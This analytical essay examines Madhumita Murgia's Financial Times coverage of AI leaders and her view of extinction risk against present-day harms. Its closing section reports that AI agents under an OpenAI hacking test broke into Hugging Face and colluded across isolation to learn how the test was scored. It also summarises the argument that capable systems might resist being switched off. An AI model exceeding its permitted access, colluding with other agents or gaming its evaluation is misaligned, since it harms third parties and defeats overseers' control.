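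Altman was right that OpenAI would need far more money. In October 2025 it reached a deal with Microsoft that removed limits on how it could raise funds, according to the South African Sunday Times (2025). By May 2026 the FT was reporting that investors questioned OpenAI's $852bn valuation, which was 29 times its valuation at the time of the interview. Altman's view of the technology also changed. In 2023 he compared OpenAI's models to a Newton who only read textbooks, and said they were never going to invent calculus. A more recent FT headline quotes him as saying "This is genius-level intelligence".

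In the interview, Altman gave no hint of trouble at OpenAI and said its partnership with Microsoft would ensure that "everybody is happy". Four days later the board dismissed him, then took him back within the week. He had not expected the dismissal, so a reporter would have needed a source on the board to learn of it in advance.

### Hassabis and Google DeepMind

Murgia has followed Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, over a longer period. She interviewed him in October 2024 for *'It feels like a watershed moment for AI'* (Murgia, 2024), after he won a share of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry. His team's software, AlphaFold, predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, a problem biologists had worked on for 50 years. Her introduction credits all three laureates with solving it, although one, David Baker, won for designing new proteins.

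The prize is good evidence that AI had advanced science, because the judges were chemists with no stake in Google. The description of it as a "watershed moment" for AI as a whole came from Hassabis himself, who used it with more than one reporter. The phrase is also in the headline of an Axios (2024) interview published on 21 October, three days before the Straits Times reprinted Murgia's. Hassabis told Axios it had been "so obvious" to him for decades that AI was the biggest thing. Company leaders who give a round of interviews tell each newspaper much the same thing, so a reporter adds most by asking questions that depart from that message.

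In a later FT report, Hassabis warned that AI investment looked "bubble-like", which is more telling because his employer was one of the big investors. The FT recommends the report in its podcast notes without naming the reporter, so it may not be Murgia's. Murgia has also quoted critics of the boom. Sarah Myers West, co-director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of big technology companies, told her that AI start-ups had not delivered on the hype. That judgement has held up only in part, as the FT in May 2026 described Anthropic's sales to businesses as booming.

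On 13 May 2026 Murgia discussed Google DeepMind on the Financial Times' *FT Tech Tonic* podcast with Murad Ahmed, the host, and Stephen Morris, the paper's San Francisco bureau chief. They considered whether Google's wealth, in-house chips and talented researchers would let it catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Less than three months later Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over running DeepMind.

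Axios reported that several top researchers had gone to rival labs and that the Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months late, which some company sources blamed partly on low morale. Hassabis gave a different reason for his own move, writing to staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture. Both accounts may be true, but only the first came from people Google had not authorised to speak. The podcast's recommended reading had at least included an FT story about the unrest, in which Google staff wanted the company to block military uses of its AI.

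Murgia also covers topics other than companies on the podcast *FT Tech Tonic*. In an episode called "Could AI make us happier?", she talked to the writer Alain de Botton at the FT's festival in September 2026 about whether AI could help people with their relationships.

### Safety talks between governments and companies

In January 2024 the FT revealed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had held secret talks with Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies* attributes the story to several people with knowledge of the meetings. It reports that the companies' scientists and policy staff met representatives of Tsinghua University, among others. The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reports that they shared concerns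 about misuse of AI and its threats to society. Neither newspaper names the FT's reporter.

None of the companies had announced the talks, so the report told readers something new, which interviews with chief executives seldom do. But readers couldn't tell who the sources were or what they hoped to gain, and people who take part in private diplomacy may well want others to think it useful.

The companies' meetings had shown that American and Chinese experts would talk to each other, but the official talks that followed went badly. The two governments met in Geneva later in 2024 and made no meaningful progress, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think-tank. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. In May 2026 Singer (2026), a Carnegie researcher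 who convenes similar unofficial talks, was still urging the two governments to start a conversation.

Murgia reported for the Financial Times (2024) that Britain and the United States had agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing AI models, under a pact modelled on their intelligence-sharing agreements. Britain had set up its AI Safety Institute after hosting a summit on the risks of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Michelle Donelan, Britain's science minister, said that she and the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, would also discuss AI's effect on the 2024 elections and the need for computing infrastructure.

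An unnamed source said the institute's testing had focused on misuse, including cyber security, and had drawn on the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. In February 2025 the government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute, which fits the source's description.

### Access and the agreement with OpenAI

Company leaders choose when to give interviews. Altman's came a week after OpenAI launched new products, and Hassabis's came within weeks of his Nobel Prize. Reporters who will need further interviews also have a reason to be less critical. No source shows that Murgia was, and the red-team article gave OpenAI's critics plenty of space. But the best-sourced parts of her company reporting come from testers and former employees, who had seen the work from the inside and no longer had to speak for the company.

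On 29 April 2024 the FT announced that it would license its journalism to OpenAI to help develop OpenAI's models. ChatGPT can also answer questions with short, attributed summaries and quotations from FT articles, with links to them. The two companies said they would together develop AI products for FT readers. They did not disclose the price of the deal.

Altman had described the need for such deals in the November 2023 interview. He said GPT-5 would require more training data, some of it proprietary. OpenAI had asked organisations for material that was not easily accessible online, especially long-form writing, which paywalled newspapers have in large quantities. One of the ten questions in *Code Dependent* is how to pay people whose writing trains AI. Under the FT's deal, the AI company pays the publisher.

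Both of the OpenAI pieces discussed here appeared before the agreement, so it cannot have shaped them. No source shows that it has influenced the FT's later coverage. The notes for the podcast's May 2026 episode on OpenAI do not mention the agreement, though a presenter could have disclosed it on air. The notes are unflattering, describing OpenAI's early lead as "evaporating" and raising the question of whether Altman is the right person to lead the AI revolution. Murgia did not appear in that episode, but she now has a larger say in how the paper covers the company. According to *FT promotes Murgia to tech and AI news editor* (Roush, 2026), the FT promoted her to that role in November 2026, putting her in charge of its global news coverage of both subjects.

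## Her position on extinction risk and present-day harms

The day after the Financial Times published Altman's remarks on "superintelligence", its podcast *FT Tech Tonic* began a five-part series on whether such a system could endanger humanity. Murgia presented it with John Thornhill, the paper's innovation editor. In *Superintelligent AI* on 14 November 2023, Murgia and Thornhill (2023) asked how close anyone was to building AI with human-level abilities, and whether a more powerful system would pose an existential risk, meaning that it could wipe out humanity or permanently take control away from people. In the trailer, they had also promised to ask how intelligent the machines really were and whether building conscious ones would be ethical.

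### The podcast series

The first episode had three main guests. Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies much of generative AI, was worried, but Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Meta, did not share his concern. The two men shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, so listeners could not decide between them on expertise alone. The third guest, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had been warning about superintelligent AI for more than two decades.

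LeCun disagrees with Bengio and Yudkowsky mostly about control. He has argued that a machine won't want to dominate people unless someone builds it to, and that language models are far from human intelligence. Bengio and Yudkowsky answer that nobody knows how to give a very capable system goals it will reliably keep to. They add that a system with almost any goal might have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

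Murgia and Thornhill had advocates speak for each position, and in later episodes they examined the assumptions behind the argument. They next asked why AI companies build machines they say they fear. Their guests included Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Dan Hendrycks, who had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI. That May, Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety had published a statement, signed by Altman and Hassabis, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. On 28 November, Murgia and Thornhill asked guests including the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell whether chatbots reason or only seem to.

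The episode of 5 December was about the Extropians, a group of futurists from the early 1990s who hoped technology would let people live longer and become smarter. Murgia introduced one of them, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, by saying that people like him see powerful AI as "the key to the evolution of the human species". Murgia and Thornhill also interviewed Connor Leahy, who fears that AI could cause extinction, and Timnit Gebru, who thinks such fears distract from the harm AI already does. Leahy and Gebru were both worried about the Extropians' continuing influence on the industry. The final episode, on 12 December, was about machine consciousness.

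This arrangement gave the sceptics plenty of opportunity to make their case, and the published episode descriptions contain no verdict on who was right. But the listed guests are all researchers, company founders or other specialists. None of them is like the labellers or the mothers in *Code Dependent*, although Murgia had already finished the book's manuscript. The series therefore has some of the imbalance she complained about seven months later.

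### Her view in 2024

Murgia gave her opinion most clearly in the interview that Hendrix published on 18 June 2024. She called herself a realist and said she had not become a pessimist "yet". She thought people who create AI often fail to see the harm it is already causing, while the public conversation is about "a far future where AI might wipe out humanity". People seemed to her "much more comfortable having conversations about existential risk" than asking how AI was failing now, whom it hurt and who should answer for it.

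Murgia's complaint was about priorities, which she attributed to technologists' preference for looking past "messy human issues". She wanted sociologists, philosophers, teachers and doctors to have a say in how AI enters their work. She did not say that extinction was impossible or estimate its likelihood. She also said that nobody in the industry was evil, so she wasn't accusing companies of inventing a threat.

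In *Exploring The Human Stories Behind AI*, a podcast she recorded with Patel in July 2024 for the consultancy Oliver Wyman, Murgia said she was "not at all pessimistic" about AI's outcomes and repeated that she was only more realistic. She used chatbots for simple jobs such as mapping business relationships, but thought they lacked the reasoning and creativity of the best people. At an undated talk in Delhi, ThePrint reports, she went further and called AI "neither artificial nor intelligent". She said the American military had used the internet well before the public did, which left time to write rules, but that there was no such gap with AI.

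She doesn't appear to have revised her view of extinction risk since mid-2024. Her podcast appearances in 2026 were on other subjects.

Murgia's position rests on three claims, any of which a reader can accept without the others: that present-day harms are real and poorly policed, that talk of extinction draws attention away from them, and that AI developers prefer to discuss the more distant risk.

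### Poorly policed harms

Her reporting on Amsterdam and Salta is good evidence for the first claim because it shows that officials can use a system before anyone has checked it properly.

Murgia gave Hendrix a technical reason for this. Deep learning systems are useful because they find patterns that people can't, but nobody can write down the steps by which they reach an answer. She therefore wanted the rules to depend on what is at stake. A company can safely use a chatbot to suggest ideas or summarise a meeting. But she thought a system that affects someone's health, job or liberty should not be used until its owner knows how to audit it.

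She wanted much more money for the science of auditing, and noted that regulators in Britain and the United States had begun to work on it. But fear of extreme risks helped pay for some of the expertise she wanted, which complicates her argument. That fear led to the Bletchley Park summit and Britain's AI Security Institute, although the institute would not normally examine a city's list of teenagers.

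Few people who worry about extinction deny that present-day harms exist. Some critics argue that these harms should come first because extinction is so improbable. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, published in Noema, argues that a superintelligent system would run into many physical limits before it could go rogue, and that work on today's problems would reduce the long-term danger anyway. If extinction is as improbable as these critics think, it hardly matters whether one subject distracts from the other. People who put the chance of extinction at one in ten will never agree with people who put it at one in a million about how much attention to it is too much.

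### Does one worry crowd out the other?

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, gives a moral version of the distraction argument. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* reproduces an interview in which she lists low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people among the people AI already harms. She says that waiting for a threat that also endangers "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the others don't matter until then. The groups she lists closely resemble those in *Code Dependent*.

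The fullest statement of the case is *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that monitors automated systems. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions, because its arithmetic settles every question in advance. If the future could hold a trillion people, an action that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a million lives on average, more than almost any present-day reform could. The probability is a guess, but a calculation that includes it will almost always rank reducing extinction risk above a reform such as a right to appeal against a welfare decision.

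For this reason they reject the reply that people can simply pursue both concerns together. They accept that work on accountability and long-term safety could inform each other in theory, but argue that in practice longtermists can't treat present harms as comparably important without giving up their method.

This is a good objection to longtermism, but many warnings about AI don't depend on longtermism. Introducing an interview recorded on 29 June 2026, Reed says that Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, expects that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. If that is right, the people at risk are already alive. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts on average to 80 million deaths, without counting anyone unborn. Critics can still object that such estimates have no sound basis, as Müller and Spielkamp do. But Murgia's phrase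 "far future" no longer describes what the people giving the warnings expect.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether the warnings distract people. They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. The researchers then compared how worried the groups were about different dangers.

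The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more than extinction did. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that the public can hold both concerns at once. Their findings are strong evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument.

The survey is weaker evidence against Murgia's version of the claim. She was talking about which conversations people choose to have, and a few headlines in a survey can't reproduce years of news coverage. Participants can also worry about more than one risk without giving anything up, whereas ministers have limited time and newspapers have limited space. To find out whether extinction displaces other subjects, researchers would need to track laws, budgets and front pages.

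Evidence of that kind is mixed. The European Union agreed its AI rules in December 2023, at the height of the public argument about extinction, and those rules cover systems used in hiring, welfare and policing. But Müller and Spielkamp point out that the foundation Open Philanthropy had given $336 million to AI safety research. They add that its fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI. This shows that people worried about extreme risks had money and access, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to present-day harms or that Heinrich neglected them.

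### What the makers of AI gain

Müller and Spielkamp also suggest why companies might like the subject of extinction. Their profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. Either way, the warning costs a company nothing in the near term, while a rule about biased hiring software might lose it customers. In OpenAI's and Anthropic's job advertisements in August 2025, they found fewer research openings on AI's effects on society than on speculative dangers. This was a quick, one-time check, but it is consistent with an earlier FT report, recommended with the podcast's fourth episode, that big technology companies were cutting their AI ethics staff.

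The Australian radio programme *The Minefield* raised a more cynical possibility in September 2025, in the notes for an episode with the journalist Karen Hao. Warnings of extinction may work as advertising, because they imply that the product is very powerful, and they can justify enormous spending to build it before an enemy does. Altman's 2023 interview partly fits this reading, since he talked about superintelligence while hoping for more money from Microsoft.

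But Murgia's own podcast had already included two counterexamples. LeCun, one of the most senior AI scientists at any company, dismissed the danger. Yudkowsky, who took it more seriously than almost anyone, had been warning about it since long before companies sold chatbots.

By 2026 some of the people building AI were asking for restraint that could cost them a lot. Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who had been a guest on the series, reported in his newsletter that about 1,300 employees of the main Western AI companies had asked the US government to help them pace AI progress. International Business Times UK's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Quits* (2026) reports that Coxon warned in September of extinction by 2030 and said that AI leaders shared the fear. His account of their beliefs is second-hand, but if it is accurate, the executives' warnings are sincere, even if they are also commercially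 useful.

Within days Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Altman and Elon Musk had all backed a slowdown, according to International Business Times UK's *Chris Murphy Says AI Industry 'Can't' Protect Americans* (2026). Murphy, a US senator, did not trust the companies to do this themselves and wanted binding rules. Nolan's *As AI CEOs clash over regulation, a new culture war is brewing* (2026) reports that the company chiefs also disagreed about who should regulate advanced AI. A slowdown that binds everyone would protect the companies already in the lead, so supporting one doesn't prove they are selfless. Still, their leaders are discussing limits on their main business, so it's hard to argue that the subject does the companies no harm.

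The claim that AI's makers prefer to discuss extinction risk is the weakest of the three as a general statement about the industry. Murgia's milder version, that engineers find human problems messy and look past them, is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. A researcher can sincerely fear extinction and still never have thought about a labeller's pay.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

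An event in July 2026 is difficult to place on either side of Murgia's division. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that agents meant to be isolated from one another had worked together on the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

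This was a present-day harm, because it had already happened and had a victim. It was also a small example of what Bengio and Yudkowsky fear. The agents got around the limits people had set for them, worked together without permission and damaged somebody else's security in pursuit of a goal. In 2024 a reporter could reasonably treat loss of control as a topic for futurists, but after July 2026 it was also a subject for news reporting.

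The break-in also shows a gap in Murgia's account of AI harm, in which mistakes spread because nobody catches them. Her account fits a false match or a bad risk score well, but the agents at Hugging Face had found a way to do something their makers didn't want. This was more than a wrong prediction that a careful official could have corrected, and an appeal procedure would not have stopped it. Her remark that AI lacks human reasoning is also a poor guide to systems that can organise an attack together.

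The incident makes the mechanism harder to dismiss as speculation, and extinction risk had seemed so remote partly because the mechanism was speculative. It doesn't show that extinction is likely, since finding out how a test is marked is a modest aim and people were able to investigate afterwards.

Her questions about accountability apply to this case. Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's test, just as Jillian York had no say in the government's face database. Murgia had said that an owner who can't audit a system should keep it away from anything important, and OpenAI's safeguards did not keep its agents away from another company's computers. She had also warned that the race between companies makes it difficult to go slowly.

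Stronger isolation and monitoring, which people who worry about extinction have long wanted, would help to prevent another break-in. They would not raise wages in Nairobi or help a mother in Amsterdam find out why her son is on a list. Those problems need labour law and a right of appeal, and a regulator with a small staff would still have to choose which problems to work on first.
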